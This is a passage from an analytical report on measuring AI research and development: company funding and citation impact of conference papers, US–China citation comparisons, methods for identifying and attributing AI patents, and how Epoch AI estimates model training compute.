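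Affiliations show which companies employ authors, but companies also pay for research at universities. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, traced this funding through 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They used funder names that Scopus extracts from papers' acknowledgements. They reviewed the frequent names by hand, matched the rest with software, and classed 3,136 of 78,333 funders as companies. This category included any funder that was neither public nor non-profit, not only the Big Tech companies in the title.

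Companies funded less than 2% of the papers in 2015, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. These shares are far below the 38% of conference papers with an industry co-author that Ahmed's team found for 2020. Company researchers seldom need to acknowledge a grant from their employer, so a paper written entirely by Google staff could easily count as unfunded. Authors also sometimes forget to name a funder. Funding records work best alongside affiliations, because they can reveal a company's support for a paper whose authors all work at universities.

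Papers with company funding had more citations:

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None recorded | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

A group's h-index is the largest number $h$ such that $h$ of its papers have at least $h$ citations each. Gnewuch and Ruas divide it by the group's number of papers and report that 12% of company-funded papers had high impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. These percentages are misleading because the threshold for high impact differs between groups. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high impact, while a publicly funded one needed 893. Comparing medians is fairer, and company-funded papers are still well ahead on that measure.

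The citation lead of company-funded papers does not show that the money made them better. Companies may choose to fund researchers who are already well known, and company-funded papers often introduce software that others then cite. The study's example is PyTorch, Meta's machine-learning library. The correlation between type of funding and citations was only 0.133. This is reported in the study as 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

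The evidence for insularity is weaker than the paper's title implies. Company-funded papers cited one another two percentage points more than other papers cited them, but publicly funded papers and unfunded papers had an even stronger tendency to cite their own groups. Company-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, with an average age of 4.79 years, against 5.03 for unfunded papers.

The data end in 2022, and they exclude NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because it was missing from the team's copy of Scopus. The study is therefore a good account of who paid for conference research before ChatGPT, but it is of little use for judging company funding in 2026.

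### Do citations measure influence or quality?

Researchers broadly agree that citations record some kind of attention, but not on how much more one can infer from them. OECD.AI uses citations to sort papers into low, medium and high "quality", though it concedes that they are far from a perfect measure. Hung uses the same data but renames the top category "high-impact", arguing that citations cannot show whether a paper is rigorous, original or reproducible.

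The sociologist Robert Merton described a norm that scientists should acknowledge the work they build on. If scientists follow this norm, citations trace the movement of knowledge. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) rely on this idea in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, a study of language research from 2000 to 2022. They compared the methods, datasets and wording in academic and company papers and found that the two groups of papers had grown more alike. Citations between the groups had also become more balanced. Because text and citations are separate kinds of evidence, their agreement supports the view that citations reflect an exchange of ideas.

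Evidence also links citations to practical use. Hung cites Gao and colleagues (2024), who found that AI papers from 1999 to 2013 had stronger scientific impact if they were also cited in patents. This is the best support for treating citations as more than academic fashion, although well-known papers may simply be easier for everyone to find, including inventors.

Citations should not be equated with quality, partly because people also cite the tools they use. Thousands of authors may cite PyTorch for this reason, which shows its influence but does not make it better research than a little-known theorem. Citation counts also depend on language, reputation, the size of the research community and the database used. OpenAlex, for example, is missing more references for articles from poorer countries and less prestigious institutions.

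Whether Chinese or American papers do better depends on the measure. Hung finds that, among the countries studied, China had about 48% of the high-impact papers and 38% of all papers in 2025, while the United States had a slightly smaller share of the high-impact papers than of all papers. Chinese papers do better by this measure. But Stanford HAI's shares of papers and citations for 2024 imply that American papers received, on average, about 1.5 times as many citations as Chinese papers.

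OECD.AI's low threshold for "high quality" probably explains part of the contradiction. The threshold is a score of 0.946, calculated as citations divided by the number of years from publication to the upcoming year. If this formula is taken literally, a 2024 paper with two citations by the end of 2025 scores 2/(2026 − 2024) = 1 and qualifies. A country can therefore do well on this measure by publishing many papers with a few citations each, even if few of its papers are very widely cited.

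Hung also reports that Chinese papers from 2025 average about 38 citations and American ones 15. Those averages are implausibly high for papers about a year old or less, so they need checking before anyone relies on them.

In Stanford HAI's figures for 2024, the United States compares better with China on measures that give more weight to highly cited papers. China has 2.4 times as many papers as the United States and 1.6 times as many citations, but slightly fewer of the 100 most-cited papers. Stanford HAI summarises its findings as "China leads in research", which is true of total papers and citations but was not yet true of the most-cited papers of 2024.

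## How AI patents are found and assigned to owners

Patents can reveal work that a company never describes in a paper. Although the record normally names an owner, analysts still have to decide which patents are about AI and which company is behind each owner's name. The data also arrive years late.

### From filing to grant

A patent record lists the inventors, the owner, and the dates of filing, publication and grant. Databases call the owner the "applicant" or "assignee". The record also contains an abstract, a technical description and the claims, which define what the patent protects. The patent office adds codes for the type of technology, and the record lists earlier documents that the applicant or the examiner thought relevant.

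If a company files its first application for an invention in January 2024, the filing date becomes the invention's priority date, which patent offices use to judge whether the invention was new. The company has 12 months to file in other countries and keep the same priority date. Most offices publish an application 18 months after that date, so outsiders would first see this one in about July 2025. The examiner may not grant the patent until 2026 or later, or may refuse it. Applications therefore reveal inventions earlier than grants do, but they include inventions that fail examination.

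Databases add further delays. ETO warns that patent offices often release information on companies' AI filings months or years after the filing date. It calculates growth over the latest three years of complete patent data, which typically fall three to six years in the past. Our World in Data (2026) updated its copy of CSET's series on AI patent applications in April 2026, but the series ends in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

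### One invention, several documents

If the company in the example also files in China and at the European Patent Office, and two of the three offices grant a patent, there are three applications and two granted patents for one invention. To avoid counting the invention several times, many analysts count patent families, which are groups of documents from one or more countries that concern the same invention. CSET counts each family as one patent, and treats it as granted if any office has granted one of its members.

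Analysts define patent families differently. The method behind WIPO's 2019 report on AI, described in *Data collection method and clustering scheme* (Gojon, Migeon and colleagues, 2018), puts documents in the same family only if they have exactly the same priority filings. Researchers at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) group applications within one country if they share at least one priority filing. Suppose one US application relies only on an earlier filing, P, and another relies on both P and a later filing, Q. The two applications form two families under WIPO's rule and one under the USPTO's.

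Assigning a family to a country is harder. If a Samsung engineer working in Canada makes an invention and Samsung first files it in the United States, the family is American by place of first filing, Canadian by inventor and South Korean by owner. CSET's country series uses the first filing. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence patent applications* (2025) notes that many patents filed in the United States come from inventors elsewhere, so this measure partly shows where companies want protection.

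### Picking out AI patents

Most searches combine keywords with classification codes. Codes work in any language and can identify an AI patent that never uses the term "AI". But patent offices need time to create codes for new technology, and they apply them inconsistently. Keywords are quicker to update but return more irrelevant patents.

WIPO's 2019 search accepted a patent family if it met any of three conditions:

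- It had a code specific to AI.
- It contained a keyword specific to AI.
- It had a more general code together with an AI-related keyword.

The search returned 369,211 families. Gojon and colleagues then removed about 8% of them, mostly old patents on automation, which left 339,828.

CSET also uses codes and keywords, but takes its definition of AI from a classification by the Association for Computing Machinery that includes applications such as banking and life sciences. Stanford HAI used CSET's patent data for its 2024 edition, but now searches PATSTAT with its own codes and keywords. OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) proposes another way to combine codes and keywords, designed to be easy to update as generative AI changes the vocabulary.

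The USPTO instead trained software to identify AI patents, as Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025) describe in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*. The team divided AI into eight areas, such as vision, speech and AI hardware, and used narrow searches to find a "seed" set of clear examples for each. It then drew an "anti-seed" set at random from patents that had generally different classification codes and no close citation or family links to the seeds. The team trained a model for each area to tell the two sets apart, then used it to score every US patent document from 0 to 1. A document counts as AI if it scores at least 0.5 in any area.

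Because the anti-seeds were very unlike AI patents, the original models were trained on few borderline cases. For the 2023 update, the team added 1,147 borderline documents that graduate students had labelled, along with labels from patent examiners. It also switched to a language model trained on patents. The new version covers 15.4 million documents published from 1976 to 2023.

The reported accuracy of these classifiers depends heavily on the test:

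| Method | Test documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPTO, original version | Random sample from outside the training data | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| Patent examiners, by hand | Random sample from outside the training data | 34.8% | 81.6% |
| USPTO, original version | 30 on which the two versions disagreed | 50.0% | 21.1% |
| USPTO, 2023 version | The same 30 | 68.2% | 78.9% |
| Fang and colleagues | Seeds and anti-seeds | 97.0% | 91.3% |

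The last row comes from Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, who trained a newer model on the USPTO's seeds and anti-seeds. Their comparison of their 97.0% precision with the USPTO's 40.5% is unfair because their model only had to separate clear AI patents from clearly unrelated ones. Citations are better evidence for their method, since patents that only their model flagged had stronger citation links to undisputed AI patents than those that only the USPTO flagged.

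At the rates measured on the random sample, the total number of patents in the original USPTO dataset would be about 93% of the true number of AI patents, but roughly six in ten of those patents would not be about AI. The dataset might serve for estimating a national total, but it would be a poor basis for ranking companies.

The examiners' scores show that people disagree about what counts as AI. In another check of the 2023 version, three reviewers each read 100 patents that this version had flagged as AI and the original had not. One reviewer accepted 59% as AI and another only 20%. Many patents describe software that receives data and acts on the result, and it is hard to say when such software counts as AI.

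Pairolero and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found WIPO's method had high precision but low recall, and they expect the same of CSET's method. For 2020, CSET's method found just over 10,000 patents and about 65,000 applications worldwide, while the USPTO's data has nearly 150,000 US documents. This gap is only indirect evidence that CSET misses AI patents, because the USPTO's total also includes many false matches. The main advantage of CSET's method is that it works worldwide.

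*Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods of identifying AI patents, using US patents from 1990 to 2019. A keyword search found 54,000 AI patents, WIPO's method 159,000, citations to AI research 178,000, and the USPTO's original dataset 595,000. Together they flagged 732,000, but all four agreed on only 1.37%, or about 10,000. Agreement could not have exceeded about 7% because the keyword search found so few patents, but even pairs of methods overlapped by 20% or less. AI patenting accelerated under the keyword and WIPO methods but slowed toward the end of the period under the other two.

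### Finding the real owner

An owner's name can be written in many ways on patents, as an affiliation can on papers. For its company data, ETO wrote a search pattern for each company's name and known aliases, and credited subsidiaries' patents to the parent where it could. ETO archived the dataset on 11 May 2026, so it will not add new companies or correct old matches.

*Owning the Intelligence* (2025) used Orbis Intellectual Property, a commercial database, to look up the owners of the patents in Stanford HAI's set of AI patents granted from 2010 to 2023. About 17% of the patents had no information on the applicant, which left their owners unknown. Among the rest, IBM had the most with 9,138 patents, followed by Tencent with 4,580 and a Baidu company with 4,372.

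But a second Baidu company appears further down the list with 1,940 patents. Together the two have up to 6,312, depending on how many they own jointly. That would put Baidu ahead of Tencent, unless Tencent also files under other names. Microsoft's patents are listed under Microsoft Technology Licensing, so a search for the exact name "Microsoft Corporation" would miss them.

Translation creates more variants. The same list includes "Beijing Aerospace University" and "Xi'an Electronic Technology University", which usually call themselves Beihang University and Xidian University in English. Japanese companies can have the same problem, since a translator might render NEC's Japanese name, Nippon Denki, as "Japan Electric". Matching the original characters or a company registration number is safer than matching the English names.

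Patents can also change owners after filing, and a database that lists only the original applicant will not show the new owner. Suppose a start-up files 40 patents and a larger company then buys the start-up. An analyst can credit the start-up to track who did the research, or the buyer to track who controls the patents now. But crediting the buyer can make it look like an early leader in work it had no part in.

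*Owning the Intelligence* identifies a parent only if it controls at least 50.01% of a company, so the company's patents are not credited to a large minority investor. The parent's place of incorporation may also be misleading. The Cayman Islands have 1,753 AI patents in the data, more than Israel. The study attributes this to the islands' tax advantages, and many Chinese technology companies are incorporated there.

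The 17% covers only missing owners, so it excludes wrong ones, and a split like Baidu's can affect one company but not its rivals. Anyone ranking a few companies should check a sample of each company's patents and search for other names the company files under.

### What the AI Index reports

Stanford HAI's 2026 edition counts 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, up from 3,866 in 2010. China had about three-quarters of them, while the US share had fallen to about 12% from a peak of 42.8% in 2015. South Korea had the most relative to population, with 14.3 patents per 100,000 people, ahead of Luxembourg (12.3), China (7.0) and the United States (4.7). Luxembourg's rate represents fewer than 100 patents.

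One of Stanford HAI's charts lists the European Patent Office and WIPO alongside countries, which suggests that the chart groups patents by patent office rather than by owner. If so, some of the patents it counts as American belong to foreign companies that wanted protection in the United States.

Its finding that the United States has "higher-impact" patents is based on forward citations, meaning citations from later patents. A patent cites earlier documents to show what others had already invented, so a frequently cited patent probably covers something later inventors had to take into account. US patents received just over half of these citations, well ahead of China's.

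China's patents are newer on average and have had less time to collect citations, which explains part of the American lead. But the US still leads when the comparison accounts for age. Stanford HAI estimates that 19% of US patents have no citations ten years after publication, compared with 44% of Chinese ones.

Patents mostly cite others from their own country, so citations from third countries are a fairer way to compare American and Chinese patents. According to figures in *Owning the Intelligence*, patents from Japan, South Korea and the European Union cited American AI patents 144,751 times and Chinese ones 17,221 times. The American patents received more than eight times as many of these citations, although China had 2.7 times as many AI patents. Language may explain some of the difference, since many foreign inventors and examiners can read English but not Chinese.

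*Owning the Intelligence* reports 137,950 citations from Chinese patents to American ones and 26,331 in the other direction. Fang and colleagues likewise find that Chinese inventors rely more on American work than American inventors do on Chinese work. Stanford HAI's statement that US filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less, therefore seems to be backwards.

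Forward citations are still an uncertain measure of quality. *Owning the Intelligence* cites research by Higham and colleagues, who found that citations, renewals and stock market reactions generally give different results for which patents are best. Fang and colleagues estimated patents' value from how share prices moved when the patents became public. AI patents were worth more than other patents in both the US and China, and US patents were worth more than Chinese ones, partly because American companies and markets are larger.

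### Do patents show who leads in AI?

Patent rankings are a poor guide to who builds the leading models. *Owning the Intelligence* counts almost three times as many AI patents for IBM as for Google. Google has produced 191 notable models since 2014, more than any other organisation, while IBM is not among the top 20 producers.

Generative AI shows the same mismatch. IEU Monitoring (2024) reports that WIPO's ranking for 2014 to 2023 put Tencent first, the insurer Ping An second and Baidu third. SoftBank was not in the top ten. WIPO's *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025* puts SoftBank first, ahead of Tencent, Ping An and Baidu. SoftBank is much better known for investing in AI companies than for developing models. Google is the only company in the new top ten with more than one notable model in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. OpenAI had 19, Anthropic seven and DeepSeek four, but none of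 the three is in WIPO's top ten.

This is partly because a laboratory founded in 2021 has had little time to build up patents, and the latest filings are not yet public. Secrecy is probably another reason. To get a patent, a company must publish how its invention works, but it can keep a training method secret for as long as nobody else discovers it. A patent on such a method would also be hard to enforce, because the owner usually can't see how a rival trained its model.

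Other companies have reasons to file far more patents than you would expect from their research alone. Some file defensively, so that they can threaten a countersuit or trade licences if a competitor sues them. A large collection helps with this even if the company never uses most of the inventions.

Governments and employers can also reward filing for its own sake. Chinese local authorities subsidized patents for years, and in 2021 the national patent office told them to phase out the payments by 2025. Patent targets for staff at universities and state companies can have a similar effect. Such incentives encourage people to patent small improvements or divide one invention among several applications. They have probably raised China's patent total, but it is unclear by how much.

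They are unlikely to explain all of the growth. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) puts annual growth in generative AI patent families at 92% for the United States and 210% for Japan. China's rate was 64%, according to the National Law Review, though from a much higher base. Inventors in China published more than 43,000 such families in 2024 and 2025 combined, more than in the previous ten years.

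Chinese universities are an important case for judging whether China's rapid growth in AI patents reflects valuable inventions. Universities and other education bodies make up under 3% of the owners in *Owning the Intelligence* but hold more than 18% of the AI patents, and six of the top 20 owners are Chinese universities. The study suggests that this growth may include many minor inventions. Fang and colleagues challenge the idea that patents from Chinese universities and state companies are mostly low-value. They found that private Chinese companies were more likely to cite patents from these institutions than from other private companies, while American companies seldom cited university patents. The Chinese citations are good evidence that companies find at least some of this work relevant, but they do not show that the typical university patent is valuable.

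Patents are most useful for finding applied work that paper databases miss. *Owning the Intelligence* counts 2,075 AI patents held by State Grid, China's state electricity company, and 2,177 held by Ping An's technology company, both more than Amazon has. Neither company would stand out in a list of notable models or a count of conference papers. Carmakers and their suppliers make up 5.2% of the manufacturers with AI patents but hold 16% of those manufacturers' AI patents, which the study links to self-driving cars.

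Chinese patents are also easier to find than papers in Chinese journals that foreign databases can no longer access. Stanford HAI gives the example of a 2022 Chinese patent on using machine learning to divide computing resources among services in a cluster. Such engineering could make large AI systems cheaper to run, but a company might never write a paper about it.

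## How training compute is estimated for individual models

Papers and patents miss much of what the leading AI companies do, so analysts also count the models that companies release and compare how much computation each one took to train. Nearly all of this work relies on Epoch AI's database. Some developers publish a model's training compute. When they don't, Epoch AI calculates it from other details they published or infers it from the model's test scores. The database still has no compute figure for more than half of its models.

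### How models enter the database

Epoch AI finds models in papers, literature reviews, company announcements and news reports. It also runs an automated web search every week and aims to add major models to its database within two weeks of release. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which sets out what the database covers, adding less prominent models can take months.

A model qualifies if it learns from data, if someone has actually trained it, and if reliable documents describe it. When a developer releases several sizes of one model, Epoch AI usually lists the version that used the most compute. It then marks a model as "notable" if it meets any of these conditions:

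- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- Its training compute cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
- It has more than a million monthly users.
- It was the best model of its time at some task of real interest, usually as shown by a recognised benchmark.
- It has similar historical importance.

Epoch AI's staff can also add a model at their discretion, for example because it performs unusually well for its cost. The cost condition gets harder to meet as models become more expensive. If the most expensive model cost $500 million, a new one would need to cost at least $5 million to meet it. The benchmark condition favours models that do well on popular tests, because a benchmark generally needs 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a peer-reviewed paper to count.

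These conditions affect comparisons between countries. In a study of Chinese training compute, Epoch AI dropped the notability requirement because Chinese models had historically been less likely to meet it.

Epoch AI also marks models as "frontier" if they ranked near the top for training compute when they came out, but its pages have given different cut-offs. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) gave the cut-off as the top ten in June 2026, as did the main data page in July. In late November, *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, gave it as the top five. Top five is the rule to use, because it is the most recent and describes the data field itself. It is unclear when the rule changed, as the *Changelog* mentions only a "clarified" criterion in May 2025. The main data page also gave the citation threshold for notability as 1,000 in July, so that page may be out of date.

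"Large-scale" models are those trained with at least 10²³ FLOP, a threshold that also appears in some AI regulation. Because this threshold is fixed, it becomes easier to reach every year, whereas the frontier cut-off rises as developers train larger models. By late November, the database had 138 frontier models and 521 that definitely or possibly passed 10²³ FLOP.

Coverage is best for language and vision models released since 2018. It is thinner for other subjects, such as audio, and for anything before 2010. Some fields are also much more complete than others. These are the figures in late November 2026, when the database had 3,731 models:

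| Field | Models with an entry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 3,656 | 98% |
| Number of parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of training hardware | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Hardware utilisation | 63 | 2% |

The 38% of models with a compute figure are not a random sample. Epoch AI notes that models trained with less compute are less likely to have public documentation. Some of the largest models also lack a reliable figure because their developers keep the details secret.

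### Two ways to calculate training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. One counts the operations training required, and the other calculates how many operations the chips could have performed.

#### Counting operations

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, a standard model multiplies each parameter by a value and adds up the results, a step called the forward pass. This takes about two operations per parameter, or $2N$ operations per token for a model with $N$ parameters.

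Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error. It takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, or $4N$. If the developer trains the model on $D$ tokens, the total is

$$C \approx (2N + 4N) \times D = 6ND$$

Repeated text counts each time. If a developer uses one trillion tokens three times, $D$ is three trillion.

Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and saw two trillion tokens once, so

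$$C \approx 6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

#### Counting chips

The hardware method uses the number of chips, how long they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or one another. For large training runs, Epoch AI expects 30–50%.

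Meta used 1,720,320 chip-hours to train Llama 2 70B on Nvidia A100 chips. Each chip can carry out up to 311.84 trillion operations per second (311.84 TFLOP/s) in the number format that Meta used. With 3,600 seconds in an hour and an assumed utilisation of 40%, the result is

$$1{,}720{,}320 \times 3{,}600 \times (311.84 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.40 \approx 7.7 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

The two results come from almost entirely different information, so the fact that they differ by only 9% strongly supports both. Epoch AI lists about 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is roughly their average.

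The assumed 40% utilisation is the least certain number in the hardware calculation. At 30%, the estimate would be 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and at 50% it would be 9.7 × 10²³. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it has enough information. An analyst can also work backwards from a compute figure to estimate utilisation. If 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP is correct, Meta's chips ran at about 43% of their peak speed.

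#### Errors in the two methods

The formula $6ND$ is an approximation, and its accuracy varies between models. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer for the 2017 model that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and got about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The model had 213 million parameters and trained on 7.5 billion tokens, so $6ND$ gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 38% more.

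Most of the excess comes from about 62 million parameters in the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. The model looks these values up instead of multiplying by them, so they need almost no arithmetic. Without them, $6ND$ gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸, very close to the detailed count. In much larger models these tables are usually a tiny share of the parameters, so the shortcut is more accurate. It can still underestimate compute for models trained on very long documents, because it leaves out some of the arithmetic used to compare tokens with each other.

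The hardware method can be inaccurate if the developer does not state the number format. Chips run faster when they use less precise numbers, and Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. MedBERT's developers trained the medical language model for a week on one Nvidia V100 chip but did not report the format, and this uncertainty alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

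### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Neither method works if the developer discloses too little about the model, its data and its hardware. In that case, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from the model's benchmark scores, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher.

When a developer hasn't disclosed a model's training compute, one method estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. The method starts with scores from models whose training compute is known. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, then finds the compute at which the curve matches the undisclosed model's score. The final estimate combines the results from many benchmarks with any available information about the developer's computing resources.

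A simple version of the curve is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b \log_{10} C)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log_{10} C = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right) - a}{b}$$

where $s$ is the score as a fraction, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for that benchmark. Suppose $b$ is 2. If the model scores 52% instead of 50%, the estimate of its compute rises by about 10%. If it scores 98% instead of 96%, the estimate more than doubles. The method therefore works badly on benchmarks that leading models have nearly mastered, which is one reason to use many of them.

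In its study of Chinese compute, Epoch AI used this approach for 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and labels the figure "low-precision".

The method overestimates a model's training compute if the developer got better results from the same compute, perhaps by choosing its training data more carefully. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency. For the leading models of 2024, it used only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 for comparison. This helps only in part, because outsiders rarely know how efficient a secret training method is.

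Epoch AI had even less evidence for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It gives no exact figure, but judges that training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP because GPT-4.1 outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. This may well be right, but a smaller model trained more efficiently could fit the same evidence.

Compute figures inferred from benchmark scores are unsuitable for studying whether compute improves those scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two. The database has a field for the estimation method, so analysts can exclude these figures first.

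### How precise the estimates are

Epoch AI gives most entries a confidence label, which stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. "Confident" means within a factor of three, so for Llama 2 70B the range would run from about 2.7 × 10²³ to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. "Likely" means within a factor of ten, and "Speculative" means within a factor of about 31.

These ranges are wide enough to put many rankings in doubt. Suppose two models have the same label, with an error factor of $f$, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. To be 95% sure that one model used more compute than the other, the ratio between the two estimates has to be at least

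$$r = f^{\sqrt{2}}$$

| Label | Error factor | Ratio needed to be 95% sure which is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | about 5 |
| Likely | 10 | about 26 |
| Speculative | 31 | about 130 |

This is probably too pessimistic for well-documented models. The two calculations for Llama 2 70B differ by much less than a factor of three. Some errors, such as assuming too high a utilisation rate for both models, also affect both in the same way and cancel out in a comparison. The table is more relevant to closed models. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate because the figure relies on secondhand reports that only roughly indicate the hardware and training time.

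Each confidence label describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), ignoring any that are blank. A model with a published parameter count but no compute figure can therefore be labelled Confident. In late November, 95% of entries had a label but only 38% had a compute figure, so the number of Confident entries is a poor measure of how many compute figures are reliable.

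The best test of an outside estimate would be to compare it with the true figure, if the developer later published it. Clear examples are hard to find, probably because a company that keeps a model's details secret at launch has little reason to release them afterwards. Less directly, analysts can compare the two calculations for an open model such as Llama 2, and Epoch AI tests its benchmark method by leaving out some of the scores to see whether the results still make sense. These checks work best on models whose developers already disclose a lot, and they cannot rule out a large error for a closed model trained in an unusual way.

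### Where the estimates break down

The most common problem is that developers do not disclose details of their models. Of the 102 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's revised count, developers released 81 without the training code and offered 47 only through an API, a service that lets customers use a model without seeing its parameters. Stanford HAI also reports that parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but this may be true only of models whose developers still publish the number, since the leading American laboratories no longer do. American models appear to use more compute than Chinese ones, but Stanford HAI cautions that it cannot fully support this comparison for recent years because of the same lack of disclosure.

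#### Sparse models

Many large models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the model. For these models, the $N$ in $6ND$ should be the number of parameters active for each token. Using a published total instead would overestimate the training compute.

SK Telecom's A.X K1, a Korean model, has 519 billion parameters and uses only some of them at a time, according to 吳 (2026), in *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型*. If a developer trained a model of that size on ten trillion tokens, with a tenth of the parameters active at a time, the training compute would be about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An analyst who used the total number of parameters would get 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times too high.

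#### Reinforcement learning

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards the good ones. For a model with $N$ parameters, generating an answer takes about $2N$ operations per token and training on it takes another $6N$, for a total of about $8N$.

Pretraining a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model then generates three trillion tokens of answers and is trained on them, that adds 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An analyst who knew only the pretraining figures would miss about a fifth of the total. The actual total could be higher, because the developer may discard many answers or use a second model to judge them.

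Epoch AI intends its totals to include training after pretraining, but only 7% of its entries have a separate figure for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The hardware method can include all the stages if the developer reports the full training time. But chips usually run less efficiently when a model is generating answers, so the normal utilisation range may be too high for training that includes this.

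#### Synthetic data

A developer can also use one model to write training text for another. The formula $6ND$ covers the compute used to train the new model, but not the compute used to write the text. If a model with 400 billion active parameters writes five trillion tokens, that takes about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a ten-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about one-thirteenth as much, so an estimate based on $6ND$ would leave out most of the compute used to produce the small model.

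This matters less when the developer uses little synthetic text. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully replace real text in pretraining, but reports that it works well in later stages of training. So the missing compute will often be in the stages that developers describe least.

#### Reused base models

About a fifth of the entries in Epoch AI's database list a base model, an existing model that the developer trained further. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in the new model's total. This is reasonable for judging what the new model can do, but it can credit a developer with compute that another company used.

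Suppose a base model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and ten start-ups each use another 10²² FLOP to adapt it. Each start-up's model would have a total of 1.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though the start-up did only about 1% of the computing. Adding up the ten totals gives 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the sum counts the base model's training ten times. The actual total is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An analyst comparing companies should use the compute that each company added, if the database has it.

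Unlike the compute field, the time field leaves out the base model's training. For an adapted model, multiplying the number of chips by the training time therefore gives a much lower figure than the compute field, though both figures are correct.

### Assigning models to companies and countries

Epoch AI lists every organisation that developed a model. It standardises different spellings of a name but treats Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as separate organisations, so anyone ranking whole companies has to combine them.

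Epoch AI calls a model an "industry–academia collaboration" only if companies and universities each supplied at least 30% of the authors. A model whose paper has nine company authors and one university author doesn't qualify. Ahmed's team counted a paper toward industry's share if it had even one industry author, so industry's share of models is hard to compare with its share of papers.

A model's country is based on the organisations that developed it. Epoch AI labels an organisation with links to several countries "Multinational". Stanford HAI uses full counting for models, as it does for papers, so a model with authors at institutions in two countries counts once for each country.

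#### Why the AI Index changed its figures

The AI Index 2026 has an original and a revised set of figures for the notable models of 2025. The Next Web (2026) reported the original American and Chinese totals on 19 April, and 吳 was quoting the revised ones by 8 June.

| | Original edition | Revised edition |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the database copy | 12 February 2026 | 22 April 2026 |
| United States | 50 | 59 |
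| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| Sum of all countries and territories in the chart | 89 | 107 |
| Notable models of 2025 | 95 | 102 |
| Notable models of 2024 | 98 | 98 |

Part of the reason is that Stanford HAI switched to a newer copy of Epoch AI's database, which had seven more models from 2025. Three of these were probably Korean. According to 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] "韓 모델 또 누락"…'AI 3강' 노린 정부, 스탠포드 지표 정조준*, Stanford HAI raised South Korea's total from five to eight after the news site ZDNet Korea and the country's science ministry asked it to check for missing models. The original five came from LG and Naver, and the revised list adds one each from Upstage, NC AI and SK Telecom.

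But new models cannot explain the whole revision. The countries in the chart gained 18 credits in total, while the number of models rose by only seven. If three of the seven were Korean, the other four would have added at most eight of the 14 credits that the United States and China gained, even if all four had both American and Chinese authors.

The most likely explanation is that some models already in the database also received new country labels. In the original edition, at least six of the 95 models belonged to none of the countries in the chart, perhaps because their labels were blank or "Multinational". New labels would also explain why China's total rose by five even though Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tsinghua, ByteDance, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax each had the same number of models in both editions. Stanford HAI gives the date of the new copy but does not explain the changes to the American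 and Chinese figures. Epoch AI could also have removed some models and added others, which the totals would not show.

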